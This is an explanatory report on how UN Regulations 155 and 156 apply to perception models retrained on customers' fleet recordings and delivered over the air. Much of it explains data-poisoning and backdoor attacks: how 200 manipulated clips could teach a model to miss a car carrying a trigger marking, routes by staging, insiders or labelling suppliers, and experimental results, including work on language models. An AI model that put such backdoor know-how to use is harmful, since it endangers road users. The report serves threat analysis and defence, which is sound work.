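# UN Regulations 155 and 156 and over-the-air updates of perception models retrained on fleet data

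## How a perception update is made from fleet data, and the rules it must pass

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, and UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, are international rules for road vehicles. A carmaker must satisfy both to sell a new model of connected car in the European Union, Great Britain or Japan. Each Regulation requires the maker to have working processes for handling security or updates, and the vehicle itself to have certain properties.

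The software covered by these rules includes the perception model, the trained neural network that turns signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into objects, lanes and signs. Other functions act on its output. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, relies on it to detect a car ahead. Makers have long trained such networks on simulations and on footage from their own test vehicles. Several now also use fleet retraining, in which they collect recordings from customers' cars, train a new version of the model on them, and send that version back to the cars over the air. Part of such an update's content therefore comes from scenes on public roads that the maker neither staged nor supervised.

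### From a hard brake to a new model

BMW opened a programme of this kind in Germany on 1 April 2026. According to BMW Group's *Start der Erhebung von Bilddaten aus BMW Kundenfahrzeugen für kontinuierliche Produktverbesserung* (2026), it covers the new iX3 and i3 and the models that follow them, and only cars whose owners have consented take part. A car records when an assistance system has prevented a collision during a motorway lane change, when the emergency braking assistant has intervened, or when the driver has braked hard or swerved. It does not film continuously. The clip holds images from the exterior cameras, data from the other sensors that monitor the surroundings, and the car's speed, direction and steering angle. BMW's English notice, *Video Data from Customer Vehicles*, states that location is also included. MarkLines' *BMW to use customer vehicle data to enhance ADAS and road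 safety* dates BMW's announcement of a wider European collection to 7 September. The enthusiast site BMWBLOG reported a limit of 120 seconds of video per event.

The car then uploads the clip. As soon as it arrives, BMW's systems delete the vehicle identification number so that nobody can assign the clip to a particular car. This also removes the easiest way for an engineer who later discovers a manipulated clip to find the others that the same car sent. The clips still carry a location. BMW Group's *Data protection* lists place, time and type of situation as details that could help to identify a person in a recording, and these details might also help to group suspicious clips.

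Accounts differ on when BMW blurs faces and number plates. According to the March press release, the car blurs them before upload, as far as is technically possible. According to BMWBLOG's September account, BMW's staff blur them before playing back an individual recording. An auditor should find out which is correct, because the timing affects integrity checks as well as privacy. If the car blurs the recording before sending it, a checksum of the raw recording will not match what arrives, so any seal on the clip has to be applied after the blurring.

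The next step is selection and labelling. A label is the answer that the model is supposed to learn, typically a box drawn round an object with a word such as "vehicle" attached. Where there is no box, the model learns that nothing is there. A post from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, co-written by BMW's cloud architect Jörg Krebs, describes the platform that BMW built with the chipmaker Qualcomm for this kind of work. Its tasks include taking in recordings, checking their quality, labelling them automatically, annotating them, and later running simulations and computing performance figures. The post concerns footage from test vehicles, so it describes BMW's tools but doesn't prove how the company handles customers' clips.

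The American maker Rivian has been more explicit about customers' clips. It says its cars tag clips before sending them, and a cloud system then organises and labels them automatically. This is faster than labelling by hand, and people probably could not label everything a whole fleet uploads. But it also means that a clip can go into training without anyone having looked at it. Volkswagen Group says the cars in its programme send camera images together with detection results from the sensors. If a maker used such results as draft labels, a mistake in the current model could pass into the labels used to train the next one.

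In training, software runs the network on a clip, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to bring the output slightly closer to the label. It repeats this many times across the whole set. The network learns to recognise a lorry from the labels, not from a rule someone wrote down, so labels that are wrong consistently enough can teach it a wrong rule.

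Rivian adds a distillation step, in which a smaller network is trained to reproduce the answers of a bigger one that would not fit on the car's computer. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said in December 2025 that the company trains a large model offline and then distils it into the vehicle, as Fortune (2025) reported. The network in the car has therefore learned partly from another network rather than directly from the clips. Rivian's model also covers driving, not only perception. In the transcript in Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, Scaringe contrasted it with the older design, in which perception hands a list of classified objects to a planner that follows human-written rules. The older design is easier to audit because an auditor can inspect the list and see whether a car is missing from it.

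The maker's engineers then test the retrained model, usually in simulation and on clips kept out of training. If it passes, they convert its weights to the format the car's computer uses, package them with version information, and sign the package with the company's cryptographic key. The car downloads the package, checks the signature and installs the model. About delivery, BMW confirms only that improvements made with the help of customers' footage will reach the cars through its over-the-air updates.

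Other manufacturers have programmes similar to those of BMW and Rivian. Volkswagen Group planned to extend its programme to around 40 European countries from January 2026, according to Škoda's *Learning from data* (2026), and Mercedes-Benz describes a similar programme in Automotive World. BMW's terms, which BMWBLOG quotes, allow it to share recordings with selected technology partners and other manufacturers, who may use them for their own development. A manipulated clip could therefore end up in another company's training set.

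### Type approval and the two management systems

Type approval is official confirmation that a vehicle model meets a regulation. The maker needs it before selling that model in a country that applies the UN Regulations. A national approval authority grants it, often relying on tests by a technical service, a test organisation that the authority appoints. For brakes or headlamps, approval mostly involves measuring a sample vehicle. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency (the British approval authority), describes approval under Regulations 155 and 156 as closer to an audit, in which the maker submits its management systems for assessment and the agency interviews the people involved.

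Under Regulation 155 the maker first needs a certificate for its Cyber Security Management System (CSMS), its organisational processes for managing cyber risk. The current text, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), requires processes for identifying and treating risks to the maker's vehicle types, testing the vehicles' security, keeping the risk assessment current, and detecting and responding to attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the post-production phase, which runs from the end of production until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. They must also manage dependencies on suppliers and service providers, which in fleet retraining would presumably include a labelling contractor or a cloud host.

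The certificate lasts for at most three years. The authority may check at any time whether the maker still meets the conditions, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not. Between assessments, the maker must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority then decides whether it needs to make new checks. A maker that starts retraining on customers' recordings partway through the three years would be wise to report it, because retraining opens a route into the car's software that the original assessors may not have considered.

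Once it has a certificate, the maker applies for approval of the vehicle type. It must have carried out what the Regulation calls an exhaustive risk assessment, covering the vehicle's parts and their interactions with each other and with external systems. It must also consider the threats listed in Annex 5, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The authority reviews the documents and then tests a vehicle by sampling, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated as high. The maker's own ratings therefore strongly influence what the authority examines, and an attack that the maker rated low or never thought of will probably get little attention.

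How far Regulation 155 applies to the maker's data centres is debatable. Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance*, assign on-board vehicle systems to Regulation 155, the supporting IT infrastructure to the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, and both to Regulation 156. Under that division, the servers that hold the training clips would fall mainly under NIS2. The division seems too simple for fleet retraining, because a server that produces the weights the car's braking depends on is an external system the car interacts with, and the risk assessment under Regulation 155 has to consider those interactions.

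Regulation 156 applies to vehicles that permit software updates. It also requires the maker to hold a certificate, in this case for its Software Update Management System (SUMS), the processes by which it prepares, records and delivers updates. Zastrow (2021) explains in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* that the maker must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any requirement of an approved system, and how and under which conditions the car may install it. Kai Frederik Zastrow was then a certification specialist at the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international association of carmakers. The maker must also confirm that the update has been adequately verified and validated, and for a neural network much depends on what counts as adequate.

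Regulation 156 requires the maker to build several functions into the car. The vehicle must be able to restore the previous version after a failed update, and it may install an update only when it has enough power to finish. The user must be able to learn beforehand what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded. If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the car must not be drivable until the installation is over. These are sensible protections against a faulty installation, but a poisoned model that installs correctly meets all of them. "Failed update" here means that the installation went wrong, not that the new model recognises vehicles badly.

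A retrained model has to go back to the authority only if it affects something the authority approved. Makers track this with the RXSWIN, an identifier for the software relevant to approval under a given Regulation X. Many software updates go out without individual review by an examiner, and the processes the authority has certified are supposed to catch the problems an examiner would have caught.

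Two engineering standards help makers to build those processes. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, including threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method for listing attacks and rating their impact and feasibility. ISO 24089 covers the engineering of software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, and names ISO 24089 as the closest match for Regulation 156. The standards are not law, and conformity with them does not replace the certificates. Oberti and colleagues say only that designing to ISO/SAE 21434 gives confidence that a system follows principles in line with the Regulation. The standard also supplies detail that Regulation 155 leaves out. The agency points, for example, to clause 7, on dividing cybersecurity work between maker and supplier, which matters because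 only the vehicle maker can hold the approval and it is responsible for every supplier in its chain.

The CSMS certificate and the type approval can come from authorities in different countries. Regulation 155 does not currently list a certificate from a different authority as a ground for refusal. A proposal of 4 May 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), would add this ground to Regulation 155 and make the equivalent change to Regulation 156. Until such a change passes, an auditor should ask who assessed the retraining process and who assessed the car, because they may be different people.

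### Where the Regulations bind, and from when

Both Regulations entered into force in January 2021, but each country or bloc decides when to make them compulsory. The EU dates below come from the Vehicle Certification Agency. Those for Great Britain come from the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme*, the government's response to its consultation. They are for ordinary cars and goods vehicles in unlimited series.

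| | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, new types | 6 July 2022 | 6 July 2022 if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics of registered cars; otherwise 7 July 2024 |
| EU, existing types or new complete vehicles | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 if the maker's updates affect approved characteristics of registered cars |
| Great Britain, new types | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
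| Great Britain, all new complete vehicles | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

Vehicles that several companies build in stages, such as a van chassis with another firm's body on it, have later deadlines. Regulation 156 becomes compulsory for these "completed" vehicles on 7 July 2029 in both the EU and Great Britain. In Great Britain, Regulation 155 applies to them earlier, from 1 June 2028. The British rules are in Statutory Instrument 2025 No. 1110, which came into force on 13 November 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). Makers that already hold approvals under the two Regulations for other markets can add them to their British approvals.

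A model already on sale in Great Britain before June 2026 may lawfully still lack both approvals at the end of that year. Most respondents to the government's consultation thought that makers who sell worldwide would have done the work for other markets anyway, which is plausible for the large ones. British small-series approvals and approvals of individual vehicles remain exempt, on the reasoning that the risks are minimal and the costs would fall hardest on makers with small volumes.

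Japan began applying both Regulations at about the same time as the EU. According to the timetable Zastrow gave in 2021, they applied from July 2022 to new vehicle types with over-the-air updates that affect approval, and from July 2024 to new registrations of such cars. China does not apply them but has drafted its own mandatory standards, which Oberti and colleagues describe as aligned with the UN Regulations.

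The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate and order recalls afterwards. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity best practices are not binding. A retrained model that goes out only to American customers therefore needs neither a CSMS nor a SUMS certificate.

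### Poisoned data and the running example

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data, or of its labels, so that the trained model behaves wrongly. If the damage is general, and the model becomes worse at recognising all vehicles, ordinary tests have a good chance of showing it. A backdoor is harder to find. It is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present, and without the trigger the model may perform as well as a clean one. (Engineers also use "trigger" for the events that make a car start recording, a sense that has nothing to do with backdoors.)

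Many of the checks on an update concern its origin. A digital signature ties the package to the maker's key. Integrity validation data, meaning checksums or hash values, show whether the file has changed since the maker computed them. The records in the SUMS show which version went to which vehicles and why. These checks are aimed at outsiders who try to insert a false update or alter a real one in transit. But in fleet retraining, an attacker could tamper with the data before the maker trains, packages and signs the model in good faith. The update could then pass every check on its origin and might still carry the attack into the fleet.

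A hypothetical case gives the question some numbers. A maker has 500,000 cars on the road that can send in clips. Its retraining set contains 2,000,000 clips, four per car on average. Someone has manipulated 200 of them:

$$\frac{200}{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

Each of the 200 clips shows a vehicle with a certain marking that serves as the trigger, such as a particular sticker on its rear, and the label omits the box that should surround that vehicle. The other 1,999,800 clips are as good as the maker's usual data and contain many correctly boxed vehicles without the marking.

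The absolute sizes matter as much as the percentage. If every clip ran to the 120 seconds that BMW allows, the whole set would be about 66,700 hours of video, which would take one person 33 years to watch at 2,000 hours a year. The manipulated clips would make up less than seven of those hours. Fifty cars that each sent an average number of clips could supply them, or someone could create them without using a car by changing the labels after the upload.

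Suppose the retrained model, which feeds automatic emergency braking, has learned the pattern in the 200 labels. It still detects ordinary stationary cars, and the braking function responds as before, but it classifies a car with the marking as open road, so the braking function does not respond. A car whose radar also feeds the brakes directly might still stop, but in this example the braking function relies on the model alone. Experiments would be needed to show whether 200 clips in two million are enough to teach a model this, but the signature on the update package would be valid either way.

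## How manipulated data could enter the training set, and what experiments show

An attacker could get the 200 manipulated clips in the example into the training set by staging scenes on the road, altering a car, breaking into the maker's servers or corrupting the labels at a supplier. These routes require very different access, and no single security control covers all of them.

All four are poisoning attacks, which change the model itself, unlike the better-known attacks that use stickers on road signs. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, divide attacks on a car's vision system into attacks on its data, its model and its input. Putting a pattern on a sign to fool a finished model is an attack on the input, and the effect ends when the sign is clean again.

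### Routes into the training set

Staging a scene requires the least access. The attacker puts an object or a marked vehicle where customers' cars will film it, and the cars record what is really there. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) assumes an attacker who can place an object in a public space but cannot submit recordings, edit labels or see the model. The scene must still trigger a recording, and the recording must get through any selection and labelling that follow. Ordinary security controls do little to prevent this attack, even when they work as intended, because upload encryption, server logins and checks that the car runs genuine software protect a recording of a staged scene as well as any other.

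Staging alone would not produce the clips in the example, because someone at the roadside cannot remove the marked vehicle's bounding box from the labels. Either the maker's own labelling would have to miss the vehicle, or the attacker would need a clean-label attack, in which the labels are correct but the network still learns a false association.

An attacker who owns a participating car can also feed its computer false images or tamper with the software that assembles the clips. The car's own protections, typically a start-up check on the software and a protected key that authenticates uploads, guard against tampering but not against false pictures shown to the camera. The servers' access controls don't help, because the car is a legitimate sender. A limit on how many clips one car may contribute would probably do more. Cars in the example contribute four clips on average, so a single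 car that supplied all 200 would stand out, but fifty cars with four each would not. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number on arrival, so it would have to apply the limit before then or keep an anonymous count.

Someone inside the maker's cloud has more freedom, because they can change clips, labels or the list of clips chosen for training without facing the protections in the car. An intruder still has to get past logins, network separation and monitoring. An employee authorised to edit the data faces little more than the logs and any rule that a second person must approve changes. Integrity validation data, such as checksums, reveal later alterations if the maker stores them where the attacker cannot rewrite them, but they don't reveal manipulated clips that the employee added before the checksums were computed.

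A labelling supplier receives clips and returns boxes. Anyone with an annotator's account there could leave out the box around each marked vehicle, which would give exactly the 200 clips in the example. The controls are the supplier's own security, the contract and the maker's quality checks. The recordings themselves don't change, so their checksums stay correct. If the maker re-labels a random 2% of its two million clips, it should come across about four of the 200, and the chance that it misses all of them is small:

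$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018 = 1.8\%$$

But four missing boxes among 40,000 re-labelled clips would look like ordinary mistakes. The reviewer would have to notice that the same marking appears in all four.

Parsons and Li consider label tampering unrealistic. They argue that outside annotations normally go through review and that companies that annotate their own data tightly control the process. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) think that attackers could infiltrate outside contractors, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. The second view seems safer for fleet retraining, because review catches inconsistent labels only in the clips that somebody reviews, and tight control does not prevent tampering by the people who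 exercise it.

### Experiments on driving perception

Researchers have planted backdoors in several kinds of driving perception models, mostly by manipulating public datasets. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that detect cars in lidar scans, and Parsons and Li did the same without changing any labels. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked lane detection from camera images. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop and passes the prediction to a planner. Average precision in the table is a detection score out of 100 that falls with both missed and false detections.

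| Work | Dataset and task | Share manipulated | Success with the trigger | Performance without it | Test outside the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | nuScenes, prediction and planning | 5% | 86% for prediction and planned path together | Close to the clean model | None |
| Parsons and Li | KITTI, lidar detection | 0.5% (16 of 3,260 scans), labels correct | 73% of pedestrians and cyclists reported as cars | Average precision 57.5, against 63.6 for the original model | None |
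| Chaturvedi and colleagues | KITTI, lidar detection | 15%, labels changed | 90–94% with lidar alone, 96% with lidar and camera | Average precision about 90 with lidar alone | About 500 recordings, including a real car with the trigger |
| Liao and colleagues | CULane and TuSimple, lane detection | 10%, labels changed | 66–76% on CULane, 81–95% on TuSimple | Accuracy 0.1 to 3.1 points lower | 100 images from closed roads, 57% success |

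The attack by Chaturvedi and colleagues is the closest to the running example. Their trigger is a small plate on a car's rear window that looks like a "Baby on Board" sign. In one version they deleted the marked car's box from the labels, and one detector then lost 95% of the boxes when the trigger was present. The figures in the table are for a version that shrinks the box instead. Two earlier lidar attacks, rebuilt with the same sign, scored only 34 to 50%, which the researchers attributed to triggers designed without accounting for how real materials reflect laser light. Adding a camera did not protect the system, even though the researchers had not altered the camera images in the training set.

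The researchers attached the sign to a real car, recorded it with a lidar and a camera, and ran the detectors on the recordings. They did not test how a poisoned model would affect a car's braking. The share of manipulated data was also 1,500 times that in the example.

Parsons and Li added a cluster of lidar points to cars in only 16 scans, left the labels unchanged and fine-tuned an existing detector on the result. When they then placed the cluster on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector reported 73% of them as cars and missed nearly all the others. The experiment doesn't quite establish that 16 scans are enough for a backdoor. The researchers had designed the cluster to make an unpoisoned detector of another type report a car, and they describe no test of the original, unpoisoned model on the same pedestrians, which might also have failed. A random cluster of the same size, when used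 in training the same way, made the detector miss every pedestrian and cyclist, and the total disruption varied little with the poisoning rate. The results therefore don't show how much of the 73% the 16 scans caused. The attack was also entirely digital, and the researchers have not yet built a physical object to produce the cluster.

In the lane-detection work, a patch of mud or a traffic cone makes the model miss the lanes, or shift or rotate them. Liao and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the training set and knows which model the victim will use, which fits an employee or an intruder better than someone at the roadside. One model shifted the lanes in 74% of cases on the CULane dataset and in 57% of 100 images taken with real cones on closed roads, by day and night, a rate that is much lower but still worrying for a safety function.

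The trigger in *BadDreamer* is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider into the first four frames of a sequence and left the next four unchanged, so the network learned to predict an empty road. They trained the planner on correct driving paths, but it still planned to drive on because it relied on the false prediction. Real riders don't vanish between two frames, so an attacker would have to edit clips rather than stage them. Checking labels would not help because this kind of network learns from the video itself, without labelled boxes.

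The example's braking function would most likely use camera-based object detection. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates above 98% for making an object disappear or change class with a single trigger. Its triggers are patterns in how objects relate to each other, so a reviewer may have no odd sticker to spot. *BadDet+* (2026) gives two reasons to be careful with high figures in this field. Earlier evaluations kept the trigger at a fixed position on the object, and models that learned from digitally inserted triggers respond less well to physical ones.

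If a model also drives the car, as Rivian's does, the trigger for a backdoor may be a manoeuvre by other vehicles. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), other cars set off the backdoor of a simulated driving agent by following particular paths. Any single frame of such a scene could look normal.

Older studies had already tried correct labels and physical vehicles. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) simulated something close to fleet retraining. Its traffic-light classifier was 99.6% accurate in the town where it was trained but only 65.5% accurate in a second town, and retraining there raised this to 98.3%. During the retraining, billboards next to some of the lights showed a different picture for each colour, while an honest labeller recorded the true colour. The attacker then swapped the pictures. Accuracy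 fell to 77% if 3 of the 37 lights had had billboards, and to 34% if all of them had. This was a pure staging attack, but three lights were 8% of the town's total, and few attackers could place billboards beside that share of lights across a continent.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an attack that used 200 altered training images with correct annotations and misdirected the detected lanes in most test images. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), a poisoned model steered a physical vehicle, though only a small laboratory robot on a model road.

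### Whether the number or the share matters

The experiments in the table manipulated between 0.5% and 15% of the data, compared with 0.01% in the example. Collecting more clean clips from a large fleet lowers the manipulated share. This makes the maker safer if a backdoor's success depends on that share, but not if it depends on the absolute number of manipulated clips.

For language models, the success of poisoning seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, although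 the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the text.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, across 161 runs on one language model. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and near the threshold it depended on the random starting conditions. The amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, which weakens this evidence.

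This might plausibly carry over to perception, because clean data provide no information about a rare trigger. The clean clips in the example contain no vehicle with the marking, so adding more of them gives the network no direct evidence that a marked car is still a car. Training on images also usually repeats the same material many times. Parsons and Li went through their training set the equivalent of about 40 times, which gave 16 scans about 640 chances to influence the network.

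Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive a middle position for a very simple network. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it shifts the input. In a linear model, the poisoned samples tilt the decision by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along the direction of the tilt, so the effect grows with $\pi\alpha^2$. A network that learns its own features can build a detector for the trigger, and the effect then grows with $\pi\alpha^4$. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate is therefore

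$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature learning}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If a maker collects 100 times as much clean data while the number of poisoned clips stays the same, an attacker would need a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature-learning network. Adding clean data therefore helps the maker, but the benefit grows slowly. Experiments confirmed the pattern on three small image datasets, none of which contained driving data.

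The results from text may not transfer directly to driving clips, for several reasons. A trigger phrase consists of the same characters every time, whereas a marking on a car changes with distance, angle, light and dirt, and the network has to learn to recognise it despite those changes. Clean clips also show plenty of cars with other stickers and correct boxes, which may teach the network to ignore stickers. Clips and documents are also different units. A two-minute clip holds hundreds or thousands of nearly identical frames, so 200 clips cannot be placed between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that worked.

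The lane-detection results of Liao and colleagues suggest that an attack's success does not depend only on the number of poisoned images. The attack succeeded more often on TuSimple, where ten per cent of the dataset is about 360 images, than on CULane, where it is about 8,800, probably because TuSimple's motorway scenes are simpler. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a study of robot-control models, the best earlier attack had a success rate of 15.5% when 1% of the data was poisoned. The new attack reached 78.2%, partly by preventing clean data from interfering with what the network had learned from the poisoned data. This protection appears to require influence over the training procedure, which a person who only supplies clips does not have.

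None of the experiments in the table kept the number of poisoned clips fixed, at a level such as 200, while adding clean driving footage until the backdoor failed. Until someone runs that test, a manufacturer should not count the size of its dataset as a protection.

### Selection, automatic labels and older data

In experiments, researchers usually put the poisoned samples directly into the training set. A clip from a customer's car has to pass through several steps first, some of which could help the attacker.

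Because BMW's cars record only around events such as hard braking, they would rarely record a marked car parked at the kerb, and an attacker would have to provoke such events or wait for them. If the maker then kept one uploaded clip in fifty at random, the attacker would need about 10,000 uploads to get 200 clips into training, which would be very laborious to stage. But makers have good reason to prefer rare and difficult scenes, since another hour of empty motorway adds little to the network's training. An oddly marked car in a near-collision might therefore have a much better chance than one in fifty of being kept.

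Automatic labelling can also either hinder or help an attack. The owner of an altered car can send false pictures but cannot normally supply the labels, and a good labelling system will put a box round a marked vehicle however strange the marking. If the marking does confuse the system, though, it may leave out the box in clip after clip. A backdoor needs consistent errors like these, rather than the scattered mistakes a tired human annotator makes. Parsons and Li's argument that review protects the labels assumes an independent reviewer, so a second automatic labeller trained on the same data would be a poor choice.

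Manufacturers normally mix new clips with older ones, which lowers the poisoned share. Further training on clean data also seems to weaken a backdoor, but slowly, as Souly and colleagues found in language models. When Liao and colleagues retrained a poisoned lane detector on clean data for 50 full passes, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. The older clips may also have been manipulated, and each new version of the model learns again from any poisoned clips in the archive.

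Augmentation, which adds altered copies of training samples, can increase the number of poisoned samples. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) considers an attacker who adds manipulated lidar scans to a public dataset so that the victim's augmentation multiplies them. The poisoned share of the training set stays the same if a manufacturer augments every clip equally, but the share of clips with a rare marking rises if it makes extra copies of rare scenes.

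The effect of distillation, which Rivian uses, is also unknown. The experiments in the table did not include this step, and the smaller network may pick up a backdoor only if the clips used for distillation contain the trigger.

### The public record

No poisoning of a vehicle fleet's training data appears to be publicly documented. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, said that knowledge of such threats came from theory and controlled experiments. It warned that wider deployment could quickly change this. The lack of known cases since then is weak evidence that there have been none. A car's failure to brake for one particular vehicle would look like an ordinary perception error, and a carmaker that found manipulated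 clips might delete them without telling the public.

The nearest real case concerns traffic data. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert presented *Google Maps Hacks*, for which he pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones through the city. Google Maps estimates traffic from the movement of phones, so it showed nearly empty streets as congested. Weckert had not broken into any system. The phones were genuine and their positions were true, so requiring a valid signature on every report would not have prevented the error, which arose because Google's system counted many slow phones in a street as many slow cars.

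A staged scene would exploit fleet retraining in much the same way, with authentic recordings that support a false conclusion, but the effects would last longer. Weckert's traffic jam disappeared from the map after the cart moved on, and anyone standing in the street could see that it was false. An error introduced by staged clips would remain until the maker replaced the perception model, and other drivers would have no way of seeing the error before a marked car was in front of them.

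## Listing poisoned fleet data in the threat analysis

Paragraph 7.3.4 of Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to protect a vehicle type against the risks identified in its own risk assessment, so a threat missing from the assessment will usually have no countermeasure. A carmaker that wants to include poisoned fleet data will probably look first at Annex 5, the list of threats that every carmaker has to consider.

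Annex 5, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, has three parts. Part A lists threats under seven headings, including back-end servers, update procedures, and vehicle data and code. Part B lists mitigations in the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's servers. No part mentions machine learning, neural networks, training data or labels, but several entries are closely related, and a manufacturer could list the attack under one or more of them.

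### Annex 5 entries that might apply

| Entry | Threat | Mitigation | Route into the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Staff abuse their privileges on a back-end server | M1: controls against insider attack | An employee edits clips or labels |
| 1.2 | Someone gains unauthorised access to the server over the internet | M2: controls against unauthorised access | An intruder edits clips or labels |
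| 1.3 | Someone gains unauthorised physical access to the server | M8: system design and access control | The same, on the maker's premises |
| 12.3 | Someone manipulates the software before an intact update process | M16: secure update procedures | Any route, if poisoning counts as manipulating software |
| 20.3, 20.4 | Someone circumvents monitoring systems or falsifies driving data | M7: access control, with a note on comparing data sources | An owner tampers with the clips that a car sends |
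| 27.1 | Someone compromises parts or supplies | M23: good practice in hardware and software development | A labelling supplier omits boxes |
| 32.1 | Someone manipulates hardware or the information that a sensor collects | M9: measures against unauthorised access | An owner shows the camera false pictures |

Entry 12.3 looks like the best match. It would clearly apply if someone swapped the model's weights after training and before signing. The case is weaker for poisoned clips, because nobody alters a program and the training software correctly produces weights from the data it is given. A maker could still argue that the weights are software and that the attacker determined part of them before the update process began. That seems reasonable, since the entry doesn't specify how the manipulation has to happen. But using this entry would help the maker very little, because its mitigation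 is secure update procedures and it already assumes that the update process is intact. Better signing or encryption would make delivery of the model more reliable without removing the poisoning.

The server entries fit much better, at least for poisoning by employees and intruders. Their heading covers servers "used as a means to attack a vehicle", which describes what happens when someone edits clips so that cars will overlook a marked vehicle. A training cluster that takes in clips from customers' cars and produces the model sent back to them is hard to exclude, although a maker might argue that it is a development tool and that the annex covers only servers "related to vehicles in the field". The controls in M1, M2 and M8 would make poisoning by employees and intruders harder, but they do nothing about staged scenes.

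The heading above entry 27.1 refers to "parts or supplies", which could include labels bought from a supplier, but the example under it mentions only hardware and software. Good practice in software development also doesn't cover how to check labels for missing boxes. The supplier rules elsewhere in the Regulation are more useful. Italy's transport ministry (2022), in its *Methods and criteria* for Regulation 155, treats the requirement on suppliers as unfulfilled if the relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements, and an examiner could apply that to a labelling contract.

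In an example from entry 32.1 that resembles a staged scene, someone holds a magnet near a sensor on the gearbox. The sensor correctly measures the magnetic field, but the field comes from the magnet, not the gearbox. A staged scene deceives a camera in much the same way. However, the magnet is on the car whose sensor it deceives, whereas the attacker's marked vehicle only drives in front of somebody else's car. The entry's mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't address staged scenes because driving a car with a sticker on a public road requires no authorisation.

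Annex 5 lists entry 6.1, on accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source, among the threats to messages that the vehicle receives. The entry's wording could describe fleet retraining, but in retraining the vehicle sends the clips. The listed mitigation is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, and a genuine recording of a staged scene would pass that test.

Nearly all these mitigations limit who can change something or show whether it has changed. Only the note attached to entries 20.3 and 20.4 addresses whether the data are plausible. It suggests correlating data from different sources to mitigate attacks on sensors or transmitted data. The note is worded more weakly, with "could" where most of the mitigations in Part B use "shall".

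In the running example, software could compare each label with the radar data recorded in the same clip. If the radar detects an object the size of a car and the label shows open road, a person would review the clip. The check could flag all 200 manipulated clips, whether an employee, a supplier or the automatic labelling system had left out the boxes. Radar also detects bridges, signs and crash barriers, so the check would raise false alarms, and the maker would have to set the threshold carefully. The check would not find a clean-label attack, because the radar and the label would agree.

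### The narrow and the wide reading

On a narrow reading, Regulation 155 does not cover staged scenes, because they change what the fleet records without anyone manipulating the software. Paragraph 2.2 gives this reading some support. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a stranger's car does not threaten any component. A misleading scene would then be a problem for safety engineers, like fog or an oddly shaped lorry. The grounds for refusing approval in paragraph 5.1.3 also support the narrow reading slightly, because they specifically mention a maker that failed to consider the threats in Annex 5, Part A, and have no equivalent wording for threats outside the annex.

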